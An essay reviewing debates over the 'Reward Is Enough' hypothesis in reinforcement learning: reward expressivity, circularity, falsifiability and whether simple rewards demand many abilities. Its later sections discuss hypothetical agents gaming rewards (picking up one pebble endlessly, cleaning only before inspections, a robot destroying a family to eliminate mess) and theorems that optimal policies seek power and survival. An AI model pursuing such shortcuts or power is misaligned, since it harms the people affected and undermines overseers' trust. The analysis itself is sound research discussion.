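One example is a choice between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 11 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble averages 5.5, so an ordinary reward maximiser takes it. A cautious agent might instead maximise the expected square root of its total reward. If it starts from nothing, the certain 5 gives √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble gives half of √11, or about 1.66, so it should take the certain 5. If it has already collected 100, the certain 5 gives √105, or about 10.25, and the gamble averages about 10.27, so it should gamble. The right choice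 depends on the agent's past rewards, which a Markov reward does not reflect unless the state records them.

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers discount rates of 0.5 or more, and requires the new reward to work for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. Under those conditions, a new Markov reward can change the totals without reordering them only by rescaling them and adding a constant. Neither change makes an agent more cautious. In an environment where the agent can reach each state by only one route, a Markov reward can express caution, because the agent's past can then be inferred from its state. But the designer needs to know the environment in detail, and the reward may not work in other environments.

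Skalse and Abate's third group of goals concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does. They call such tasks "modal", after the philosophical term for facts about possibility and necessity. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A squirrel can obey this instruction without ever going back there. In a particular forest, a reward can express the instruction by penalising every place from which there is no way back, but a forest with different rivers and fallen trees would have a different list of such places. Skalse and Abate proved that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each environment, but that no single ordinary reward works in all environments unless the modal part is irrelevant.

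How serious this is depends on what we expect a reward function to do. Skalse and Abate think that listing the dangerous places in advance defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments. However, tasks that a reward function cannot express can sometimes still be learned. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that learn some tasks of all three kinds by trial and error, but maximise something other than a single expected sum. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective and orders them by what they can express.

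### The practical case for separate rewards

Vamplew and colleagues also have arguments for vector rewards that don't depend on these theorems. One is that a squirrel that receives a single number for food and safety combined can't tell how much came from each. An agent that receives them separately can learn policies for many trade-offs and switch at once when safety becomes more important. They also dispute Silver and colleagues' view that a single cumulative reward is the general problem and multiple objectives are a special case. They point out that a single reward is a vector with one entry, so vectors are the more general case.

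These are good reasons to build agents with several rewards, but they don't show that intelligence needs them. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward can account for knowledge, learning and imitation, and can give rise to language, though in their view not to language as complex as human language. They also accept that an agent maximising one reward could in principle develop several internal rewards, much as natural selection for reproduction produced animals with many drives, but they think designing the separate rewards directly would be more practical. They also object that the pebble collector in "Reward Is Enough" resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. That is an argument against building such an agent, and it assumes that the agent would be intelligent.

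### The third dogma

The debate has since turned to whether the axioms are reasonable. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions the field takes for granted. The other two are the field's focus on environments at the expense of agents, and its treatment of learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop. They want to abandon those two, but ask only for a "nuanced approach" to reward. They argue that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, often without noticing.

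*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* particularly doubts completeness, the axiom that any two outcomes can be compared. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, it asks how one would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. A reward function can rate the two as equally good, but it cannot represent them as incomparable. At a March 2026 journal club, reported by Hadi in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, Michael DeWeese replied that brains do have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as beach walks and apples. He thought apparent violations of the axioms might come from the shortcuts that limited brains use. Abel agreed that it helps to know what reward commits us to, whether or not we accept it.

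Hamidi and Deacon also reject completeness on evolutionary grounds, arguing that grass and grasshoppers succeed in different niches and nothing ranks one above the other. This argument seems weaker, because a grasshopper could have a complete ranking of its own possible lives even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass. Their argument from survival budgets is stronger because it concerns the goals of a single animal. Hamidi and Deacon accept that having many drives does not by itself rule out a scalar reward, since a fixed formula can combine them.

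Others question how much expressive power matters. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that the expected sum of rewards is a poor main measure for agents that never stop learning. Their objection is about evaluation, not about what rewards can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that reward's history has had less to do with its expressive power than with its usefulness for computation. A goal language can be convenient to learn from even if it cannot express some goals.

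### Why reward-is-enough needs less

All these counterexamples bear on the reward hypothesis, which is about every goal. But the reward-is-enough hypothesis requires only one goal that a reward signal can express and whose pursuit would produce intelligence. Bowling and colleagues make clear that their theorem concerns the older reward hypothesis.

They do link the two through the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If that definition is right, and every goal comes down to maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Goals that a reward cannot express block this argument, but Silver and his co-authors rely on a different one, that a rich environment makes even a simple reward hard to maximise.

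A critic who uses inexpressible goals to object to the reward-is-enough hypothesis would have to show that some ability arises only in agents that pursue such goals. Vamplew and colleagues come closest when they argue that persuading someone while keeping their trust requires balancing several objectives. But an agent with a Markov reward of one point for each round pebble it collects might also need to persuade people while keeping their trust, because people who stop trusting it will stop bringing it pebbles.

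## Whether the hypothesis is circular or impossible to refute

Roitblat thinks the reward-is-enough hypothesis is circular because "Reward Is Enough" defines intelligence as the ability to maximise reward and then offers reward maximisation as an explanation of intelligence. If he is right, the hypothesis is true by definition and no observation could refute it. But a claim can also be irrefutable without being circular. "There is a unicorn somewhere" is not true by definition, yet no search could prove it false. "Reward Is Enough" contains some sentences that are true by definition and at least one important claim that, like the unicorn claim, is irrefutable without being circular.

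### Roitblat's three propositions

Roitblat sums up the paper in three propositions:

- Maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence.
- Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
- Maximising reward is the measure of success.

If maximising reward is the measure of success at achieving goals, then intelligence is the ability to maximise reward. The hypothesis then amounts to "maximising reward is enough to produce the ability to maximise reward", which is true but useless. Roitblat compares it to Molière's joke in which a student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. He also compares it to saying that people accumulate money because they want to be wealthy, when being wealthy means having accumulated money.

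The substitution is valid, so the charge depends on whether Silver and his co-authors assert all three propositions. They do write that intelligence "may be understood as a flexible ability to achieve goals", and Sutton's remark that a general ability to maximise reward is intelligence "almost by definition" supports Roitblat's reading. But Roitblat quotes only the first half of a sentence for the proposition about success. Silver and his co-authors wrote that success, as measured by maximising reward, "demands a variety of abilities associated with intelligence". The omitted second half is the demand claim, which isn't a definition.

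Perception, memory and language can all be defined without mentioning reward. A researcher can test whether a squirrel remembers where it buried its nuts without knowing how hungry it is. "A squirrel needs memory to keep its hunger down" therefore connects two things that we can measure separately, unlike "opium has a dormitive virtue", which only restates that opium causes sleep. Roitblat's charge of circularity applies to the word "intelligence" but not to the abilities on the list.

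General intelligence is a harder case, because Silver and colleagues define it as the ability to achieve a variety of goals in different contexts. But they try to explain it by the pursuit of a single goal, and succeeding at one goal is different from being able to succeed at many. Roitblat relies on this difference when he objects that there is no evidence that AlphaZero, which is superb at Go, could even learn Monopoly. If maximising a reward and having general intelligence meant the same thing, AlphaZero could not do the first without having the second.

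A definition also has no counterexamples, but critics have offered counterexamples to the demand claim. One concerns the kitchen robot that supposedly needs social intelligence to persuade children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in a paper also called *Reward Is Not Enough*, replies that the robot could instead keep the kitchen clean for ever by destroying every source of mess, including the pets, the children and their parents. One can argue about whether a robot could overpower a family without understanding them, but the answer depends on facts about robots and families rather than on a definition.

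### Sentences that are true by definition

Still, "Reward Is Enough" contains definitions that read like discoveries. It defines a "good agent" as one that performs well at maximising cumulative reward, so saying that good agents obtain a lot of reward adds no information. Silver and colleagues also write that "if an environment needs social intelligence", then "reward maximisation will produce social intelligence". If "needs" means that no agent can score highly without it, this is true in the same way that everyone who passes a swimming test can swim. Their factual claim, which appears in brackets between those two clauses, is that an environment may need social intelligence because it contains animals or humans.

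Another claim is false as it stands, although it looks true by definition. Silver and colleagues argue that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its cumulative reward, then "any abilities that are repeatedly demanded by its ...". Suppose a squirrel that gathers nuts from the ground raises its yearly reward from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, then to 1.875, halving the distance to 2 each time. It improves for ever and never reaches 2. If earning 3 requires burying nuts, the squirrel may never learn to bury them. The conclusion follows only for agents that eventually get close to the highest possible reward, and the main dispute is whether learning agents do so.

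The hypothesis has a similar gap in its use of "maximise". Silver and colleagues assume that the agent is limited by its machinery, such as the number of neurons in its brain. An agent with a dozen neurons could therefore maximise its reward, in the sense of doing as well as a dozen neurons permit, without having memory or language. The demand claim has to be about agents that reach some high level of reward, rather than agents that simply do their best, but Silver and colleagues do not specify that level.

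The remaining claims are empirical rather than definitional: that relieving hunger requires skilful handling of nuts, that a squirrel that minimised pain would need much the same abilities as one that minimised hunger, and that powerful learning agents will "in practice" develop general intelligence.

### Claims that something exists

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. A universal claim such as "all swans are white" meets this standard because one black swan would refute it, though no number of white swans could prove it. An existence claim such as "unicorns exist" does not, because a search that finds no unicorns can't rule them out, even though finding one would prove the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that this difference was one of his reasons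 for rejecting the rival view that a meaningful statement is one we can verify, since that view would count "unicorns exist" as scientific.

The demand claim is that every agent that earns a high reward in a rich environment has certain abilities, so a single agent that earned a high reward there without them would refute it. Silver and colleagues allow a good agent to use "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", which exposes the claim to more possible counterexamples, because any agent that anybody ever builds could be one. But no one can refute the claim until someone finds or builds an agent that earns a high reward in a rich environment.

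If the learning conjecture is that some algorithm, perhaps undiscovered, would learn general intelligence from reward, then it is an existence claim and hard to refute. One success would prove it, but a failure would show only that the algorithm tested was the wrong one. Silver and colleagues also decline to guarantee sample efficiency, so if an agent has learned nothing after a billion steps, a defender can always say that it needed two billion.

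The conjecture as written is about "powerful" agents in "complex" environments, and its defenders can also use either adjective to explain a failure. They can say that the agent wasn't powerful enough or that its environment was too simple. The McGill lecture slides on the paper state that most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough". That may well be true, but someone testing the conjecture needs to know what makes an environment rich before seeing which abilities develop in it.

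Many scientific claims combine "all" and "some", which can make them even harder to test. *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) discusses the example "for every metal there is a melting point". The philosopher John Watkins had argued that observation can neither prove nor refute such statements. We can't check every metal, and if one doesn't melt, we may not have heated it enough. "For every rich environment, some algorithm learns general intelligence from reward" has the same form. Adding a limit makes such a statement refutable. For example, "every metal melts below 3,000 °C" is false because tungsten melts at about 3,400 °C. The learning conjecture would need a similar limit on experience and computing, and the algorithm would need to be named in advance.

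Failures can still count against an existence claim without refuting it. Suppose we think there's a 50% chance that a unicorn lives in one of 100 forests, each equally likely. If we search 50 of them and find nothing, the chance falls to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5), or one in three. Failed attempts to learn general intelligence from reward should lower our confidence in the same way, but it's unclear by how much, because nobody knows what fraction of the possible algorithms people have tried.

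### Why an ideal agent proves little

It is easy to prove that a reward-maximising agent exists if we ignore limits on computing. Suppose a squirrel lives for 100 steps. At each step it makes one of 10 possible observations and then chooses one of 4 actions. A policy is a table that gives an action for every sequence of observations the squirrel might have made so far. There are finitely many such tables, so at least one earns as much expected reward as any other. But the table needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries for the last step alone, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

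Picking the best table would also require knowing the environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, doesn't need that knowledge. It considers every computer program that could produce its observations and rewards, and discards those that conflict with what has happened so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more. Then it takes the action with the highest weighted total of future rewards.

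Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the shorter program counts eight times as much. If the shorter one predicts a reward of 1 for digging under an oak and the longer one predicts −5, the weighted average is (8 × 1 + 1 × (−5)) ÷ 9, or about 0.33. An agent that expected 0 for doing nothing would therefore dig.

Nobody can carry out this calculation, because it covers every possible program and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will eventually output. A computable variant called AIXItl considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. However, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and 100 bits is far too short to describe a forest.

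Even with unlimited computing power, it is hard to say in what sense AIXI is best. It is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in this setting, because some environment rewards any given behaviour, however foolish. The encoding claim is trivial for much the same reason, although it involves choosing a reward, rather than an environment, to fit the behaviour.

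Silver and colleagues distance themselves from theories like AIXI, which they call "theoretical but incomputable", and require that an agent act in real time with limited memory. So they can't use AIXI as evidence for the learning conjecture. But if the conjecture sets no limit on experience or computing, it adds little to what AIXI already provides in theory.

The guarantees of ordinary reinforcement learning have a similar weakness. Some algorithms provably find the best policy if they try every action in every situation often enough. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a machine trying every action at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself.

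### Three senses of "maximise"

Turner's essay is mainly about what "maximising reward" means, and much of the confusion over the hypothesis comes from failing to distinguish different senses of the phrase. An agent behaves as if it maximises a reward when no other behaviour would earn more of it. Reward shapes an agent when a training process uses it to change the agent's policy. An agent aims at reward when it chooses actions because it expects them to produce reward.

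A small calculation illustrates how reward can shape an agent that doesn't aim at it. A robot either puts rubbish in a bin or stands still, with a 50% chance of each. A simple training method keeps a score for each action, starting at 0, and makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to its score. The robot bins some rubbish and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the method raises the score for binning by

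learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of the action) = 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

and lowers the score for standing still by the same amount. The probability of binning rubbish rises to e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 73%. Reward appears in the rule that changes the robot, but the robot itself needs only the two scores. If someone switched off the training and the reward, it would go on binning rubbish 73% of the time.

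Turner proposes testing whether an agent aims at reward by offering it a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. If a robot trained to bin rubbish learned that a person rewards it by pressing a button, and that it could press the button itself, Turner expects that it usually wouldn't, because its past rewards strengthened decisions about rubbish, not about buttons. Training favours robots that earn a lot of reward, but it equally favours robots that bin a lot of rubbish, because the two go together during training. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so.

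Turner acknowledges that the argument covers only methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. Other algorithms might produce agents that aim at reward, and some people seem to care about reward for its own sake. AIXI aims at reward by construction, but Turner doubts that real training leads towards anything like AIXI.

None of this refutes the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which doesn't require anyone to aim at reward. A squirrel that cares about nuts and has no notion of satiety might need all its intelligence to keep its hunger down. But the three senses of "maximise" have different consequences. The encoding proof establishes that every agent behaves as if it maximises some reward, but this is no evidence of how the agent learned. Reward shapes every reinforcement learning agent, including those that stop improving long before they reach the maximum.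 The demand claim applies only to agents whose behaviour actually earns a high level of a particular reward. Arguing from "all animals maximise reward" in the as-if sense to "so reward made them intelligent" changes the meaning of "maximise" partway through.

### Natural selection and by-products

Critics called natural selection circular long before anyone said the same of the reward hypothesis. If "the fittest" means "those that survive", then "survival of the fittest" means only that survivors survive. The encyclopedia article *Karl Popper* recounts that Popper at first denied that evolution was a scientific theory. He called it a "metaphysical research programme", a framework that can't be tested but may still help science. He later wrote that he had changed his mind about the "testability and logical status" of natural selection.

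Biologists avoid circularity by separating fitness from survival. They define fitness as the number of offspring we should expect from an animal with certain traits in a certain environment. If lightning kills one of two identical twin squirrels, the twins were still equally fit, and the one that died was unlucky. Biologists can therefore estimate fitness from traits beforehand and test their estimates. For example, they can predict that birds will catch more pale moths than dark ones on sooty trees, then check whether this happens. A reward explanation likewise needs to separate the reward from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

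A subtler criticism accepts that selection is real but doubts that it explains every trait. Roitblat draws on the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who in 1979 attacked the habit of finding a purpose for every feature of an organism. Their best-known example is the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces between the arches. Anyone who puts a dome on arches gets such spaces, and the artists decorated what was there, but the mosaics fit so neatly that the architect might seem to have designed the building around them.

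Some abilities could be spandrels, or by-products of other abilities. If a squirrel's brain, built for remembering nuts, also happened to recognise tunes, its musical ability would have arisen without serving any reward. This would count against the claim that all abilities "subserve" reward, but not against the learning conjecture, because an engineer who wants a musical machine would accept one whose musical ability was a by-product.

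Gould and Lewontin's other example, as Roitblat retells it, suggests that explanations by purpose can be testable. Some scholars had explained Aztec human sacrifice as a solution to a shortage of meat. If so, the Aztecs should have used the meat efficiently and given it to the hungry. Instead, privileged people who already had enough food ate only certain parts of the victims. The explanation could be refuted because it proposed a single, fixed purpose.

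In 2001, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith divided adaptationism, the view Gould and Lewontin had attacked, into three positions. Empirical adaptationism holds that natural selection accounts for most features of organisms. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the most important question in biology is why organisms appear designed, and that selection is the answer, even if many features have other causes. Methodological adaptationism is only the advice that biologists look for adaptations first, because this is a good way to make discoveries.

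These positions have close counterparts in the debate over reward. The learning conjecture is an empirical claim about what reward will produce. Silver and colleagues make an explanatory claim about which question matters when they write that reward explains why an animal needs to tell crocodiles from logs. Sutton told AIhub that reinforcement learning concerns what a mind is computing and why, a level of explanation he thought AI and neuroscience had neglected. He also called the idea of a single reward number "my null hypothesis for as long as I can", which is closer to methodological advice. A failed experiment might be strong evidence against the learning conjecture but hardly any evidence against the advice.

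### How two purchases can refute a theory of choice

Critics accused economists' theory of utility of being empty. If people maximise utility, and we learn their utility only from what they choose, then any choice seems to fit the theory. In 1938 Paul Samuelson began to work out which choices the theory rules out, an approach later called revealed preference, and as few as two purchases can be enough to contradict it.

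On Monday, nuts cost $1 a bag and berries $2, and a shopper buys 1 bag of nuts and 2 of berries, written (1, 2). On Tuesday, nuts cost $2 and berries $1, and the shopper buys (2, 1).

| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | $5 | $4 | (1, 2) |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | $4 | $5 | (2, 1) |

On Monday the shopper could have bought (2, 1) and had a dollar left over, enough for another bag of nuts, which would have made (3, 1). The shopper chose (1, 2) instead, so (1, 2) must be at least as good as (3, 1). If more is always better, (3, 1) is better than (2, 1), so (1, 2) is also better than (2, 1). The same reasoning about Tuesday shows that (2, 1) is better than (1, 2). These conclusions contradict each other, so no utility function that rises with each food can fit both purchases.

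Mongin took his example of an all-and-some statement from utility theory, which says that for every shopper there is some utility function that the shopper maximises. Although there are infinitely many utility functions, the two purchases rule out all those in which more is better, because they contradict a property that all such functions share. Observing one agent fail to learn cannot rule out all learning algorithms in this way, but a mathematical proof about what any algorithm must do sometimes can.

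The contradiction depends on assumptions. Without "more is better", a utility of zero for everything fits both purchases, just as a reward of zero fits any behaviour. The shopper's tastes might also have changed overnight, or the shopper might enjoy buying whatever is expensive. Economists have to rule out such possibilities in advance for their theory to be testable. The same test would work on a squirrel that had to press levers for its food, with the number of presses taking the place of the price.

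Glukhov argues that if income is the reward, crime counts against reward maximisation, because a typical criminal earns less over a lifetime than lawful work would have paid. Entrepreneurs count against it too, since most of the benefit of innovation goes to other people. A defender can loosen the definition of reward by adding "calling" or "personal fulfilment". But once the reward includes everything that might move an entrepreneur, Glukhov thinks it becomes impossible to say what entrepreneurs are maximising, or how they could know they are doing it. The theory looks false when reward is defined narrowly and empty when it is defined broadly, and the reward-is-enough hypothesis faces the same dilemma.

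### Judging a framework by its predictions

A defender may answer that Popper's test is too strict for a general framework. Popper discussed a similar case, the principle that every event can be causally explained. If "can" means only that it is always logically possible to construct an explanation, the principle is trivially true. If it means that strict laws govern everything that happens, the principle is a claim about the world, but Popper thought no observation could refute it. He therefore excluded the principle from science and replaced it with the rule that scientists should never give up looking for causes. The claim that abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" might also work best as a rule, that researchers should ask what reward any ability serves.

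The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging such rules by their results. In his account, scientists protect the central assumptions of a research programme and adjust other assumptions when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 they found Neptune about where the calculations had put it. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its path, but nobody ever found it.

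Abel and colleagues defend the older reward hypothesis along these lines, saying that it doesn't really deserve the name "dogma" because Sutton meant it to organise people's thinking, and it started a research programme that led to many of the field's best-known results. This is a good defence of reinforcement learning as a field, but it does less to support the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which appeared in 2021. AlphaZero and the Atari agents came earlier, so the hypothesis accommodates their results but didn't predict them.

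Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, replied to Roitblat that he had seen many arguments that neural networks could not in principle perform some task, and that the networks had always eventually performed it. This is a fair reason to be wary of arguments from impossibility, but it provides little evidence about reward, because many neural networks learned from labelled examples or by prediction.

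"Reward Is Enough" makes some risky predictions, mostly about rival approaches. Silver and colleagues suggest that a system trained only to predict text may lack language that responds to its surroundings, serves a purpose, or deals with situations that no existing text covers. Their doubts about imitation are another example. These are predictions in Lakatos's sense, because they were uncertain in 2021 and others have since built many such systems. Nearly all of them contain the word "may", however, so they would not be refuted if what they describe did not happen.

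Someone might also concede that "intelligence is the ability to maximise reward" is a definition and defend it as a good one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* applies a standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a new definition of an old word should be judged by how satisfactory it is, rather than by whether it is right. It should be exact and simple, stay fairly close to ordinary usage, and help scientists to state general laws. For example, zoologists gained by adopting a concept of fish that excludes whales, although people had used the word more broadly. It is reasonable to ask whether a reward-based definition of intelligence would be as useful, but even a definition that met Carnap's standard would not explain why anything is intelligent.

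The restatement "Interaction + Goals are enough", from the McGill slides, is harder to refute than the original hypothesis. It drops both the single number and the maximisation, and nearly every animal interacts with its surroundings and has goals. The slides go on to give the original hypothesis in full, so the restatement doesn't show that Precup, one of the 2021 authors, has retreated from it. The restatement also may not be Precup's. McGill University's page for the 2025 course lists Precup as an instructor, but Precup and Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz split the lectures, according to the introductory slides, and the lecturer isn't named in the slides on "Reward Is Enough".

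### What would count against each claim

The encoding claim is a theorem, so no observation can count against it. But choices like the shopper's would refute a stricter version, such as the claim that a squirrel maximises a fixed reward that rises with each food it eats. The five conditions that Bowling and colleagues set out similarly show how the reward hypothesis could fail, because a goal that breaks one of them is an exception to it.

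An agent that earned a very high reward in a rich environment without one of the supposedly necessary abilities would count against the demand claim. Suppose squirrels with no memory for places found their buried nuts by smell and stayed as well fed all winter as the best-fed squirrels with good memories. Then relief from hunger would not demand that kind of memory, at least in that forest. A defender could say that a perfect squirrel would do even better by using both smell and memory. This is hard to check, because researchers can calculate the highest possible reward only in environments too small to count as rich. Silver and colleagues also make their claim only for "most if not all" abilities, so they would have to say how many exceptions they could accept.

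Researchers could test the robustness claim by writing down 20 simple rewards before building anything, training agents on each reward in the same rich environment, and giving the most successful agents the same tests of perception, memory, planning and social skill. It would count against the claim if the agents that collected pebbles best could plan but had no social skill, while those that stayed alive longest had social skill but couldn't plan, or if most of the 20 rewards required hardly any of these abilities. The tests need successful agents because an agent that has learned little may lack an ability that its reward does require.

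A pattern of failed experiments could count against the learning conjecture far more than a single failure would. Researchers would first have to specify a learning method, a reward, an environment and tests of general ability. They could then give the agent ten, a hundred and then a thousand times as much experience, making its environment richer at each stage. If its reward kept rising while its test scores stayed flat, and the same thing happened with several quite different methods, this would be strong evidence against the conjecture. If the reward stopped rising, that would also count against the conjecture, but not against the demand claim.

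## Whether simple rewards demand many abilities

Silver and colleagues support the demand claim mainly with examples, and the pebble collector is the most ambitious of them. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble, and no other reward.
2. There are ways to collect far more pebbles than an agent could by wandering about and picking them up, such as following the tides, hiring people or building machines.
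3. These methods require abilities such as planning, persuasion and engineering.
4. No agent without these abilities can collect as many pebbles.
5. The agent collects nearly as many pebbles as any agent could.

It follows that the agent has these abilities. Few people would deny that machines collect pebbles faster than hands, or that building machines takes skill. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, that there is no easier route to a high reward. Silver and colleagues hardly defend it, writing only that the agent "may need to" do the things on their list.

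The abilities an agent needs also depend on how high the reward has to be. Suppose an agent can collect 500 pebbles a day by hand, 5,000 with a shovel and a cart, and 1 million with a quarry and a hired workforce. It needs little more than eyes and hands to collect 400 a day, but something like a company to collect 900,000.

A reward for collecting pebbles supports the argument that simple rewards demand many abilities, because there is always another pebble to collect. A reward for satisfying hunger supports it less well, because a squirrel that is full can't do any better. A squirrel that lives under a bird feeder might stay full just by climbing a pole, and would gain almost nothing from remembering where it had buried nuts or from bluffing its rivals.

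### Cheaper routes to the same reward

The pebble reward has a loophole. The agent gets +1 each time it collects a pebble, so it could pick up and drop the same pebble forever. At one pickup a second it would earn 86,400 a day, about 17 times as much as the agent with the shovel and cart, without knowing anything about tides. To earn even more, it might build machines that pick up and drop pebbles faster, so the very highest rewards might still require engineering. A designer could close the loophole by rewarding each pebble only once, but would then need a rule for telling pebbles apart.

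A worse problem is that adding a constant to the squirrel's reward determines whether the squirrel needs its intelligence. Silver and colleagues describe the reward as "satiation (i.e. negative hunger)", as if the two were the same. Suppose hunger runs from 0 to 10, and rewards stop when the squirrel dies. If the reward is minus its hunger, a squirrel that lives for 1,000 steps with an average hunger of 2 scores −2,000, while one that runs straight to a hawk and dies after one step scores about −2. The best policy is then to die at once, which takes hardly any ability. If the reward is 10 minus its hunger, the long life scores 8,000 and the short one about 8, so the squirrel does better by surviving.

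The kitchen robot could also earn its reward through shortcuts. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* points out that removing all the food would make a kitchen cleaner, though this might not suit the people who use it. If occasional human inspections determine the reward, the robot could clean only before an inspection. That would take some skill at predicting inspections, but not the social skill of persuading children to make less mess.

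A defender can reword each reward to exclude the shortcut. But Silver and colleagues reject the idea that "only a carefully constructed reward" could produce general intelligence, so the more careful the wording has to be, the weaker their robustness claim becomes.

### What most rewards have in common

One theorem supports part of the robustness claim. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open.

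Suppose a squirrel comes to a fork. The left path leads to a hollow that it can never leave, and the right path leads to a clearing from which it can settle in either of two trees. The squirrel maximises its average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three places. The hollow is best in two of them and one of the trees is best in the other four, so going right is optimal for most of the assignments.

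Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function, shuffling which states get which rewards, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each option. Death resembles the hollow because it is a single state with no way out, while a living agent can usually end up in many states. In Pac-Man, most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

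The result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power by how well it could do on average across a range of rewards. They give an example environment where going north leads to more power, but going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of randomly chosen rewards because north is a detour.

The theorem applies only to finite environments with certain symmetries, and only to optimal policies, which learning agents rarely find. It also counts every shuffled version of a reward function equally, though designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Most importantly for the demand claim, it concerns what agents do rather than the abilities they need to do it. Staying alive benefits both a pebble collector and a squirrel, but it doesn't necessarily require many abilities, since a tortoise does it largely by having a shell.

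### Agents that must have learned about their world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to proving that success requires a particular ability. It proves that if an agent that accepts goals as instructions does well at a wide enough range of them, its choices contain a model of its world. This model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each result.

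Suppose each shake of a branch has a 30% chance of bringing down a nut. We give a squirrel a goal that it can achieve either by turning left and then getting a nut from at most k of its next 100 shakes, or by turning right and then getting a nut from more than k. It can't change the odds, so it should choose the more likely outcome. For k = 29 it should turn right, which succeeds 54% of the time, and for k = 30 it should turn left, which succeeds 55% of the time. If we try every k and see where the squirrel switches, we learn that the chance of a nut is about 30%. A squirrel whose policy did not reflect this chance could not reliably switch in the right place.

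A less competent squirrel might switch a little early or late. The error in our estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability, and n is the greatest number of subgoals the agent can be asked to achieve in sequence. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. The goal with 100 shakes has 201 subgoals, one for the turn and two for each shake. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42 / (200 × 0.9)), or about 0.05. With 10 shakes, it could be as large as 0.15. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model.

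The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment whose rules never change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out death, and it must not choose actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to partly observable environments. It also proves a version that needs far fewer goals, although the number still grows exponentially with the length of the goals.

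But all these results are about agents that can pursue many goals, and the pebble collector has only one. If a squirrel only ever wants nuts and always shakes the oak, we can infer that oaks are at least as good as the alternatives, but not whether an oak yields a nut 30% or 90% of the time. The squirrel may never have learned that rate. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no model of the world to be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step.

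Silver and colleagues could reply that an agent pursuing one reward over a long life in a varied world will have many subgoals. The theorem might then apply to those subgoals, but someone would first have to show that collecting pebbles requires enough of them and that the agent must do well at nearly all of them. Even then, the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains information about the world, not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could explain how abilities such as social cognition arose from simple goals, but that seems hasty, because an agent can have the information an ability requires without having the ability.

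### Abilities that nobody rewarded

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment on unrewarded abilities, in which teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders got +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move and scoring began. The play area had boxes and ramps, but the agents got no reward for using them.

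At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the simulation allowed because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

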